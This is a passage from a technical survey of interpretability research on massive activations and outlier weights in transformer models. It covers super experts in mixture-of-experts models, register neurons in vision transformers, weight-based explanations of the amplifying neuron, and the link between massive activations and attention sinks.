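It is less clear that the failed runs trained super weights. According to the method description, the researchers chose the top weights by size, but according to the limitations section, they used the coordinates that Yu and colleagues found from spikes. The published list has only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 must have come from somewhere else. The removal experiment showed that large weights are often not critical. The safest reading is that training only a set of very large weights is harmful, whether or not the set includes the few that the model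 can't do without.

The cause is also uncertain. Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which leads to a large gradient and then a large update. But they also argue that AdamW, the training algorithm they used, makes updates smaller for exactly these weights. The trained weights changed by 8% on average and by 31% at most. Every run used the same learning rate, so the results don't show whether a lower rate would have avoided the collapse.

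### Tracing outliers in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the single feed-forward layer in each block with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its score. A spike in this output could come from one or several of the selected experts, so tracing it to a neuron requires first finding which experts produced it.

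Su, Li and colleagues call an expert that creates massive activations a super expert. Their search has two stages:

1. Run sample texts through the model and note the layers in which massive activations form.
2. For every expert, record the largest magnitude that its down-projection ever produces. Classify the expert as a super expert if it is in one of the noted layers, if its maximum is in the top 0.5% of all experts, and if it exceeds a tenth of the largest maximum in the model.

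In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest maxima are 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth is 63.5. In each of the three models tested, the number of super experts found didn't change when the percentage cut-off varied between 95% and 99.9% and the fraction of the largest maximum between 7% and 10%. The search also found the same three experts in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B from different stages of training.

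| Model | Experts in total | Super experts | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | one each in blocks 1, 2 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | one each in blocks 3 and 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 1 | block 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | seven blocks between 8 and 35 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activations build up over three blocks. Removing the super expert from one block eliminates that block's contribution, and removing all three super experts eliminates the massive activations. The router gives these experts exceptionally high scores at the first token, which is also the attention sink, and spreads its scores more evenly at other tokens.

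To measure how much the models depend on these experts, Su, Li and colleagues skipped them whenever the router selected them. As a control, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts in the same layers. The first three rows show the average over nine tests of general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, and the last two show the average over five harder tests, including competition mathematics and programming.

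| Model | Unedited | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | WikiText-2 perplexity without super experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.22% | 55.00% | 70.21% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 60.27% | 43.90% | 60.18% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.84% | 49.38% | 67.68% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 69.37% | 4.02% | 68.97% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.64% | 1.81% | 75.51% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

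The perplexity of DeepSeek-R1 rises only from 3.33 to 5.18, but the model loses nearly all its ability to solve hard problems. Its answers start almost sensibly and then degenerate into a single repeated word. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when the text before it is correct. A model that reasons at length has to continue from its own output, so small errors can accumulate.

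The control is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token, and random selection would rarely include one. Some of the damage might therefore come from removing components that are always active, whether or not they create massive activations.

Some experts in the last block also produce extreme outputs. Removing three of them from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, so the search considers only layers where massive activations form.

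Su, Li and colleagues traced the spikes in Qwen3-30B-A3B to three weights, one in each of the model's three super experts. The weights belong to neurons 711, 59 and 423, and all write to channel 940. Without them, the model began to solve 3x + 7 = 25 and then kept repeating "Wait, no, that's not".

Wesel independently found super weights in the same three experts, but not in three other mixture-of-experts models. Those models also had spikes, but still produced coherent text after he zeroed the candidate weights. Some candidates were false alarms that appeared with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt, "Apple Inc. is a worldwide tech company", but vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. In other cases, spikes remained after the deletion, but only in the input or only in the output of a down-projection, so the procedure could not link them to another weight.

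So a model can depend on an expert without depending on any single weight inside it. Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is different because its training balances work between experts in a way that may let them specialise more. He did not test this because it would require expensive training runs. His examples of gibberish come from an unusually random sampling setting. With normal settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately.

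### Moving outliers in vision transformers

Deleting a neuron's output tests whether an outlier depends on it. A more demanding test is to activate the neuron somewhere else and see whether the outlier appears there. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) did this in models that process images.

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues had earlier found that a few patch tokens, mostly in plain background areas, develop very long vectors and draw much of CLS's attention. They trained new models with additional tokens, called registers, which took over this role from the patch tokens.

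Jiang and colleagues wanted the same result without retraining. They ran 1,000 images through OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and measured the longest patch vector after every layer. Outliers appeared after the feed-forward layer of block 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high values at the outlier patches. In DINOv2, a larger model trained on images alone, the outliers appeared in block 17, and fewer than 25 neurons had such values.

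Their algorithm for finding such "register neurons" is simple:

1. In each image, mark the patches whose final vectors are longer than a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. Average the value of every neuron over the marked patches and over all the images, up to a chosen block.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, ten in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2.

Unlike the search for super weights, this one looks for neurons rather than individual weights. It averages over many images because the outliers' positions vary between images.

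To move the outliers, the researchers took each register neuron's highest value in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then developed a long vector and CLS attended to it, while the original outliers disappeared. The researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart by choosing several patches at once.

Random neurons from the same layers had no such effect, even when given the register neurons' high values. The effect therefore depends on both a neuron's value and the weights that carry it to the channels. In OpenCLIP, several register neurons have especially large output weights at the same channels, such as 408 and 579, while random neurons do not. Similarly, two neurons in Llama-13B write to one channel through super weights.

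Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their values, lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by about 20%. Moving the outliers to an additional blank token instead kept accuracy at 71.3%. OpenCLIP evidently needs the outliers, but as far as this test can detect, their location can change freely, even to a token outside the image. For language models, the experiments with mean values left open whether the location of massive activations matters.

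Moving the outliers out of the image even improved DINOv2's performance on some tasks. On one standard dataset, an automatic method correctly located an object in 53.8% of images, up from 32.2% and close to the 56.2% for a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP hardly improved on the same task.

The location does matter for the patch that receives the outlier, because that patch loses its own content. Jiang and colleagues used this to defend CLIP, the OpenAI model on which OpenCLIP is based, against misleading labels. If someone writes the name of a different object on an item, CLIP often classifies the item as that object. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the writing cut the success rate of such attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the text did.

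The added token differs somewhat from a trained register. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that trained registers mostly represent recognisable visual concepts, while outlier patches are more closely tied to structure and texture. Disrupting what the registers represent also changed the model's internal representations more than doing the same to outlier patches. Jiang and colleagues did find that a simple classifier could identify the object in a photograph about equally well from either kind of token, but that comparison tests only one kind of information.

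## Explaining the neuron from its weights

Tracing spikes identifies a neuron with a huge value, but it doesn't explain how the value became so large. Normalisation keeps the inputs to a feed-forward layer moderate. In Llama-3.2-1B, the largest input to the layer that creates the massive activations is about 8.8, but the largest output is around 400. The layer's weights explain most of this increase.

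### Growth with the square of the input

Neuron k has the value

a_k = SiLU(g_k · h) × (p_k · h)

where h is the normalised input and g_k and p_k are the neuron's rows in W_gate and W_up. SiLU(z) equals z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and 1 and indicates how far the gate is open. It is about 0.95 at z = 3, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.05 at z = −3. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(z) is almost z, so

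a_k ≈ (g_k · h) × (p_k · h)

Doubling h doubles both factors and so quadruples the neuron's value. *PowLU* (2026), which proposes a replacement for this kind of gate, describes the same growth and attributes outliers during training to it. In a layer with one input matrix and no gate, a neuron's value grows only in proportion to a large input, although such layers can also produce massive activations.

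The product also depends on the angle between the two rows. With the gate open, the largest value that any input of length |h| can produce is

½ (g_k · p_k + |g_k| |p_k|) × |h|²

This maximum is |g_k| |p_k| |h|² if the rows are parallel and half that if they are at right angles. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found nearly parallel rows in the neurons behind the massive activations of Llama-2-7B. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, found that matching gate and up rows become steadily more aligned during training, and calls this alignment a potent amplifier. But going from right angles to parallel only doubles the maximum. The length of the rows and the direction of the input can make a much bigger difference.

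### One direction that triggers every outlier channel

Sun, Canziani and colleagues extend this argument from one neuron to the whole layer. They assume that SiLU(z) ≈ z for a spike token, so channel j receives

y_j ≈ Σ_k W_down[j, k] (g_k · h)(p_k · h) = hᵀ U_j h, where U_j = Σ_k W_down[j, k] g_k p_kᵀ

U_j is a matrix with d rows and d columns, and an expression like hᵀ U_j h is called a quadratic form. Swapping the rows and columns of U_j doesn't change the result, so one can replace U_j with its symmetric part, S_j = ½ (U_j + U_jᵀ). A symmetric matrix has d eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If the eigenvectors s_1, …, s_d have length 1, the output is

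y_j ≈ λ_1 (s_1 · h)² + … + λ_d (s_d · h)²

For the massive-activation channels of Llama-2-7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than all the others. Ordinary channels have no such eigenvalue. Writing λ for the dominant eigenvalue and s for its eigenvector gives

y_j ≈ λ (s · h)² = λ × d × cos²(s, h)

The last step holds because a normalised vector has length √d, if one moves the learned normalisation weights into the matrices that follow. (The paper prints √d and an unsquared cosine here, which does not follow from its previous line.)

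The factor d explains how a moderate input can have such a large effect. Llama-2-7B has d = 4,096 channels, so an output of 2,557 requires λ cos² to be only about 0.62. An eigenvalue of 10 and a cosine of 0.25 would be enough.

The dominant eigenvector s is nearly the same for all the massive-activation channels, so a single trigger direction activates them all. We would expect this if one neuron supplies most of the output. S_j then differs between channels only by the factor W_down[j, k], so the eigenvectors are identical and the eigenvalues are proportional to the entries in the neuron's column of W_down.

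Sun, Chen and colleagues measured four massive activations in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B: 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These values allow a rough check of whether the ratio between the two channels stays fixed across tokens. If the first two values come from one token and the last two from the other, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68.

The size of U_j (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) depends only on the weights. In Llama-2-7B, it is exceptionally large only for the massive-activation channels, and only in the emergence and cancelling blocks. It also identifies the three massive-activation channels of Llama-3-8B. We can therefore find these channels without running any text through the model.

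The trigger direction determines when the neuron fires, and the neuron's column determines which channels receive its value. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Which the Eye Fears*. They describe the direction as generic because it could amplify many channels, and find that the down-projection selects the few that receive the result.

Uneven columns may matter for more than massive activations. Stahlberg and Kumar (2025), in *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, found that neurons whose outgoing weights vary a lot in strength are more important to performance than neurons with uniform ones. Using this property to choose which neurons to remove worked considerably better than using magnitude.

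### A worked example

The invented layer below has three channels and two neurons. Neuron 0 is an amplifier. Its gate and up rows are long and parallel, and its column is very uneven. Neuron 1 is ordinary.

| Neuron | Gate row | Up row | Column of the down-projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | (0.1, 10, −4) |
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |

Suppose first that the normalised input is (1, 1, 1). Neuron 0 has a gate value of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which SiLU leaves almost unchanged, and an up value of 9, so its value is about 9 × 9 = 81. Neuron 1 has a gate value of 1 − 1 = 0, so its value is 0. Multiplying 81 by the column of neuron 0 gives outputs of 8.1, 810 and −324.

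For the vector (1.2, −1.2, 0.3), which has almost the same length, the gate and up values of neuron 0 are both 0.9. SiLU reduces the gate value to 0.64, so the neuron's value is 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.58. Neuron 1 has a gate value of 2.4, which SiLU reduces to 2.2, and an up value of 0.3, so its value is 0.66. Channel 1 receives 10 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.66, or about 5.9.

| Input | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Channel 0 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
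|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 81 | 0 | 8.1 | 810 | −324 |
| (1.2, −1.2, 0.3) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.4 | 5.9 | −2.1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The quadratic form gives the same answer for the first row. For channel 1, the dominant eigenvalue is 10 × (3² + 3² + 3²) = 270, and its eigenvector points along (1, 1, 1). The other two eigenvalues are smaller than 0.2. The input (1, 1, 1) has the same direction as the eigenvector, so the cosine between them is 1 and the formula gives 270 × 3 × 1² = 810. For channel 2, the dominant eigenvalue is −4 × 27 = −108, which gives −324.

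The quadratic formula applies only when the gate is open, so it fails in the third row. Reversing the input changes the sign of both factors, so the formula again predicts 810. But the gate value is now −9, which SiLU turns into −0.001, and channel 1 receives only 0.1.

### A linear approximation that finds the same kind of direction

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, looked for the trigger differently. They replaced the gated part of each feed-forward layer with its best linear fit, which turns the whole layer into one matrix. The input direction that a matrix stretches most is its leading right singular vector, and the matching output direction is its leading left singular vector.

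They then returned to the real layer and fed it a unit vector along each right singular vector. In block 1 of Llama-2-7B, only the leading one produced a very long output vector. First tokens had a component of about 1.5 along this direction, while the same tokens in second position had a much smaller component, except for a few such as delimiters. On average, the feed-forward layer of block 1 increased the length of a first token's vector from 3.49 to 932.

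The left singular vectors give the direction of the output. Wang and colleagues collected all vectors longer than 500 from 1,000 passages of WikiText and found that they pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1° between pairs. They also approximated each whole block by a matrix. Its leading left singular vector was within 6.05° of the common direction in block 1 and within 2.93° in block 30, but the angles were large in the blocks between.

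A straight-line approximation works even though the layer's output grows with the square of its input, because the gate closes on one side of zero. If the gate were always open, a neuron with parallel rows would give the same output for an input and its negative, and the best line through inputs spread evenly around zero would be flat. With one side closed, the best line slopes upwards. The method also works for models without a gate, such as Pythia and GPT-2.

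*TWEO* (2025), which proposes a way to train models without extreme outliers, tests a similar decomposition on a real outlier of 880. It writes an output as a sum of terms, each the product of a singular value, the input's alignment with a right singular vector, and a weight row's alignment with a left one. The three factors in the dominant term are 18.189, −5.6165 and −9.1847, which multiply to about 938. The paper reports a simulated value of 884. It warns that the formula leaves out the activation function and can therefore predict outliers that don't occur.

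Wang and colleagues also removed the component along the trigger direction just before the feed-forward layer in block 1 of Llama-2-7B. The long vectors disappeared, but the model produced random text. This result is consistent with the experiments that set massive activations to zero.

### Why first tokens and delimiters match the trigger direction

The first token attends only to itself, so attention changes it in a fixed way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that in the early blocks this steers its vector towards the trigger direction, whatever the word. Wang and colleagues tried 32,000 random vectors as the first token in Llama-2-7B. After block 1, even these were longer than the vectors of ordinary tokens, whose average length was 46.88.

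The two papers' accounts of delimiters conflict. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as the vector of learned normalisation weights, so these tokens have unusually large values after normalisation. They therefore attend mainly to themselves and go through much the same fixed transformations as a first token.

Wang and colleagues argue that attention plays little part for these tokens. They removed every attention layer from Llama-2-7B and fed in each vocabulary token on its own. Four of the five longest vectors after block 1 belonged to the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the beginning-of-sequence marker. The embeddings and feed-forward layers alone can therefore make a delimiter match the trigger direction.

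But attention must affect which delimiters spike in the intact model, because Llama-2-7B has no other way to move information between tokens or to mark their positions. Without attention, every full stop would have the same vector, so all of them would spike. In the intact model, only the first full stop or line break spikes, probably because later delimiters attend to earlier tokens, which moves their vectors away from the trigger direction.

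### A single input channel as the trigger

Mao and colleagues looked for a simpler description of the trigger. To rule out any effect of meaning, they ran Llama-3.2-1B on five sequences of five random tokens, without the beginning-of-sequence marker. In the example they describe in detail, the first token's input to the feed-forward layer of block 1 was 8.807 in channel 894 and below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in that channel. Only the first token developed massive activations.

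They then proved a theorem about what happens when one input channel becomes very large. Let x be the value in channel i, and hold the other channels fixed. Neuron k then has

gate value = x · W_gate[k, i] + b_k

up value = x · W_up[k, i] + c_k

where b_k and c_k are the contributions of the other channels. These constants matter less and less as x grows. If W_gate[k, i] is positive, the gate opens and the neuron's value approaches x² · W_gate[k, i] · W_up[k, i]. If it is negative, the gate closes and the neuron's value goes to zero. The layer's output is therefore

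y = x² · y* + terms that grow more slowly than x²

y* = Σ_k W_gate[k, i] · W_up[k, i] · (column k of W_down)

where the sum covers only neurons with a positive gate weight for channel i. For a large negative x, it covers those with a negative gate weight instead. This explains why massive activations appear for only one sign of the gating channel.

The theorem holds for every input channel, so something must distinguish channel 894. Mao and colleagues computed the coefficient of each neuron for all 2,048 input channels,

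α_k = W_gate[k, i] · W_up[k, i] · (length of column k of W_down)

with α_k = 0 if the gate weight is not positive. They measured how much of the sum of the squared coefficients comes from each neuron. For channel 894, neuron 1417 supplies 99.98% of it.

They also gave each channel a concentration score based on entropy. The score is 0 if all 8,192 neurons contribute equally and 9.011 if only one contributes. Channel 894 has the highest score, 9.009. The average is 2.908, the score a channel would have if about 450 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing.

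Column 1417 of the down-projection is concentrated on a few channels, and y* points within about 0.3° of that column. Su, Li and colleagues had earlier found the same neuron by tracing spikes.

A high concentration score does not guarantee a large output, since one neuron could supply nearly all of a very small total. Mao and colleagues therefore also tested the layer with random inputs. They drew each value from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large numbers, and gave it a random sign. When they swapped the largest value into channel 894, the output had massive activations. Swapping it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not have this effect. With distributions that produced larger extremes, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400. Mao and colleagues describe only two control channels, but the scan of the weights covers the rest.

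Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis on five more models:

| Model | Emergence block | Gating channel | Sign | Dominant neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
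| QwQ-32B | 4 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |

They identified the gating channel as the one whose average input differed most between the first and second tokens. This rule failed for QwQ-32B because several of the channels with the largest differences already held massive activations, so they instead took the first of the top ten channels that did not. In every model except Llama-3.2-1B, two or three neurons together produce the massive activations, and their weight columns have similar shapes.

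The gating channel probably does not control the outcome alone. When Mao and colleagues overwrote it at the first token of ten ordinary sentences, that token remained an attention sink until the value fell somewhere below −2.5. Values near 1, which are normal for other tokens, did not remove the sink. Presumably the first token's other channels each contribute a little to activating neuron 1417. If so, the trigger is still a direction, with channel 894 as its largest component.

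### The dispute over the gate

Mao and colleagues object to the assumption that SiLU(z) ≈ z. They compared all the gate values at the first token before and after SiLU, using the cosine similarity of the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths, both of which would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing. They consider the assumption approximately correct only for Llama-2-7B, the main example of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

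The last column below is the product of the other two. It equals the average of σ(z) over all neurons, weighted by z², so it indicates how open the gates are overall.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
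| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The objection is correct for the layer as a whole. In the two Qwen-based models, neurons with wide-open gates account for only about 4% of the squared length of the gate vector. Most of the gate values with large magnitude are negative, and SiLU reduces them almost to zero.

But this doesn't refute the explanation of the massive activations. Neurons with closed gates contribute almost nothing to the output, so SiLU(z) ≈ z needs to hold only for the few neurons that supply the massive activations. A gate value of 3 or more would keep the error below 5%. The theorem of Mao and colleagues relies on the same approximation, since it yields x² only for neurons whose gates have opened. The published figures average over thousands of neurons, so settling the question would require measuring σ(z) for the dominant neurons alone,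 such as neuron 1417 in Llama-3.2-1B.

Still, the gate matters for predictions made from the weights. The matrix U_j treats every neuron's gate as open, so a neuron with large weights and a closed gate would distort it. The quadratic form also gives the same output for an input and its negative. If channel 894 dominated the form, setting that channel to −25 would produce very large activations, but when Mao and colleagues did this, the massive activations disappeared. Their version avoids both problems by leaving out neurons whose gates close, but only in the limit of a very large x, and 8.8 may not be large enough to ignore the other channels.

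### The part of normalisation

Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the normalisation just before the feed-forward layer gives the first token about the same length as other tokens in the early blocks, but a much greater length in block 6, where the massive activations emerge. In that block, the first token's values are concentrated in channels with large learned weights.

Shi and colleagues also removed each of the two parts of the emergence block in turn. Without the normalisation, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward layer, large values still developed in the middle of the model but faded in later blocks. They conclude that the feed-forward layer generates and sustains the massive activation, and that normalisation regulates its size.

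Normalisation has such a strong effect because of the square law. If a larger learned weight doubles the input along the trigger direction, the output quadruples. Normalisation also divides each vector by its overall size. In Llama-2-7B, this increases the average first token's length 18-fold before the feed-forward layer in block 1, from 3.49 to 64 (the square root of 4,096), before the learned weights apply. However, the division gives every token the same length, so only the learned weights can favour the first token at this step.

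Moving the normalisation weights into W_gate and W_up leaves the output unchanged, so whether they belong to the normalisation or the feed-forward layer is partly a matter of convention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues move them in their derivation, so their quadratic form already includes what Shi and colleagues attribute to normalisation weights, and the two accounts are compatible on this point.

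### Five analyses of Llama-2-7B

Llama-2-7B is the best model for comparing the methods, because several groups have studied it in detail. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) adds another method, which is to feed in the beginning-of-sequence marker and rank the neurons of the emergence block by the size of their values.

| Study | What they examined | Block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | spikes entering and leaving the down-projection | 1 | super weight [2533, 7890] |
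| Oh and colleagues | largest neuron values | 1 | neurons 7890 and 10411 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | quadratic forms | 1 and 30 | very large for the massive-activation channels |
| Wang and colleagues | singular directions | 1 and 30 | match the direction of the long vectors |
| Mao and colleagues | gating channel | 1 | channel 310, neurons 10411 and 7890 |

All five studies agree that the massive activations emerge in block 1, and the three that identify neurons all include neuron 7890. The agreement is informative because the methods use different quantities. Yu and colleagues looked for spikes during a run, while Mao and colleagues selected candidate neurons by their weights, using a run only to find the block and the gating channel and to check their choice.

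Neuron 10411 is missing from the super-weight list, although its column resembles the massive activations closely enough to pass Mao and colleagues' test. The two methods can give different results because the coefficients α_k include only channel 310's contribution, while a neuron's actual value depends on all input channels. The super-weight search also stops once the largest activations have shrunk enough, so it can miss a second contributor.

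Two studies also identified the same neurons in Llama 3 models. Oh and colleagues ranked neurons 2427 and 198 highest in block 1 of Llama-3-8B. Mao and colleagues found the same two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training Llama-3.1-8B.

Shi and colleagues list layer 6 as the origin in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, which would be blocks 5 and 6. One would expect the same block in both versions, because fine-tuning rarely moves massive activations. Both results also conflict with the other studies of closely related models, which point to block 1. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues' list agrees with other work.

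Oh and colleagues also tested how much of the layer's effect on accuracy comes from these neurons. They turned off the top five by setting their gate and up rows to zero. In a second test, they kept those five and turned off the rest of the layer's neurons. The table shows the average accuracy on five tests of reading, science and common sense.

| Model | Unedited | Top five neurons off | All other neurons off |
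|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters had nearly normal accuracy with only one neuron kept in this layer. The other neurons still matter for predicting text. When Oh and colleagues kept only the top five neurons in Llama-3-8B, average perplexity rose from 8.2 to 21.0. Removing those five instead raised it to 122.7.

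### What the weights leave unexplained

The quadratic form and the gating-channel theorem both assume a gated feed-forward layer. The main tests used dense models, in which every token passes through the same feed-forward layers, and Mao and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models to future work. They also note that in a few models the trigger may be spread over several channels, which an analysis of one channel at a time can't fully describe. Wang and colleagues' linear method covers models without gates, but it is a cruder approximation.

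The published comparisons also don't establish whether the three descriptions of the trigger match. For Llama-2-7B, these are the shared eigenvector, the leading right singular vector and input channel 310. If they describe the same thing, the two vectors should be nearly parallel, and both should have a large component in channel 310 after accounting for the normalisation weights. Checking this would require only the model's weights.

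None of these analyses explains why training turns a particular channel into the trigger, as Mao and colleagues say explicitly. The growing alignment of gate and up rows would help an amplifier form, but it doesn't determine which channel triggers it. The choice of channel may be largely accidental, since models trained with different random seeds develop massive activations in different channels.

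Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied three Llama models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. They found that later layers read little from the massive-activation channels, because the corresponding weights in the query, value, gate and up matrices are unusually small. In the matrices that write to the stream, the weights for these channels are not unusually small. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training suggest that the reading weights became small before the feed-forward layer became an amplifier.

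## What the outlier channels contribute

Researchers have proposed three roles for outliers. Massive activations in the middle blocks may supply a constant that steers attention, all-token outliers in BERT and in the last layer of newer models may push predictions towards frequent words, and the channels that vary most in fine-tuned models may hold information about a task. More than one of these proposals can be true, because they mostly concern different outliers.

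### From massive activation to attention sink

The link to attention begins with the normalisation before each attention layer. The table is based on the four largest magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B. The calculation assumes, as their ratios suggest, that two of these magnitudes belong to each of the model's two spike tokens, and it omits the learned normalisation weights.

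| Channel | Token A, stream | Token A, normalised | Token B, stream | Token B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger massive channel | 2,622 | 55.1 | 802 | 55.0 |
| Smaller massive channel | 1,547 | 32.5 | 477 | 32.7 |
| Typical channel | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Token A's spikes are more than three times as large as token B's, but normalisation makes the two tokens almost identical and shrinks what distinguishes one word from another to nearly nothing.

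Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace what follows from this. If a and b are the two massive channels, the spike token's key in any attention head is

k_s = W_K n ≈ n_a · (column a of W_K) + n_b · (column b of W_K)

Everything on the right is nearly fixed, so the key is nearly the same for every spike token in every text. In practice, these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the space available to a head.

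A fixed key attracts attention only if the queries of other tokens point towards it. Suppose that in some head the spike token scores 8 with almost any query, while 100 other tokens score about 2. The softmax then gives the spike token e⁸ / (e⁸ + 100e²), or 80% of the attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that queries pointed towards the spike keys in heads with sinks, but were about equally far from spike and ordinary keys in heads without them. This part of their evidence is descriptive and comes from a two-dimensional picture of one representative head of each kind.

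An and colleagues found that in block 2 of Llama-2-7B, just after the massive activations emerge, the match between queries and keys is concentrated in dimensions 58 and 122 of the head's vectors. To mark position, Llama's standard code rotates these two dimensions as a pair, by only about 14 degrees per thousand tokens. This slow rotation would explain why distant tokens can attend to the sink almost as easily as near ones.

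### Interventions on the sink

Mao and colleagues tested the link in Llama-3.2-1B. They ran ten ordinary sentences through the model and overwrote only the gating channel, number 894, at the first token's input to the feed-forward layer of block 1. They then measured the first token's share of attention in block 2, averaged over all heads and tokens.

The share was 0.89 at the usual gating value of 8.81 and at every value down to −2.5, then fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. At −25, the massive activations had also disappeared. The standard deviation across the ten sentences was below 0.03.

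This is causal evidence, because one number at one token controls the outcome. But −7.5 is far from ordinary tokens' values in this channel. Such an unusual input could change the layer's output in other ways too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the massive activations. The remaining 0.46 is also hard to interpret, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second to only two tokens. Perfectly even attention would therefore give a share of 0.46 in a five-token sentence and 0.29 in a ten-token one.

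Li nearly eliminated the attention sink in Llama-3-8B by clamping the channels that carry the massive activations. The freed attention spread across many tokens instead of concentrating on another one. Attention from each token to itself and to the token before it hardly changed, while the entropy of the attention shares rose from 1.37 to 3.84, roughly the difference between dividing attention evenly among 4 tokens and among 47.

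The same edit left the sink in place in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, even though massive activations appear one or two layers before the sink in both models. That order alone therefore does not show that the activations cause the sink. Li attributes the difference to architecture, since GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm while Llama uses RMSNorm and rotates all of each query and key. The three models also differ in size and training data, so this explanation needs a test in which only the normalisation changes.

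The causal link between massive activations and attention sinks is well supported for two Llama models but does not hold in every model. Some models have sinks with hardly any massive activations.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put unused attention

An attention head that finds the name a pronoun refers to has nothing useful to add at a comma. But its attention weights must still sum to one, so without a sink it would have to add some average of earlier tokens' value vectors to the comma's residual stream.

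The effect of a sink is easiest to see by separating it from the rest of the head's output. If s is the sink token, the output at token t is

o_t = A_ts · v_s + (1 − A_ts) · Σ_r B_tr · v_r

where the sum covers the other tokens and B_tr is the share that token r would receive if the sink were absent. An and colleagues found that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so the first term adds little. The second term is the head's ordinary output, multiplied by 1 − A_ts. They also found that the sink's share varies from about 20% to 95%. At 20%, the head keeps four fifths of its ordinary output, and at 95% it keeps only a twentieth.

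Sun, Chen and colleagues described massive activations as a bias, which corresponds to the first term. An and colleagues argue that the scaling in the second term matters more. To compare the two accounts, they trained five small GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each and gave four of them an explicit substitute for part of the sink's effect.

| Change to attention | What it provides | Did outliers form? |
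|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | yes |
| Add a learned constant to the output | fixed bias | yes |
| Add a learned vector, weighted according to the query | bias that depends on context | yes |
| Add a learned key and value that compete for attention | bias and scaling | no |
| Multiply the output by a factor computed from the input | scaling | no |

Outliers were absent only in the models with a way to scale the output. A bias alone was not an adequate substitute, which supports the scaling account. However, the comparison has only one model for each change.

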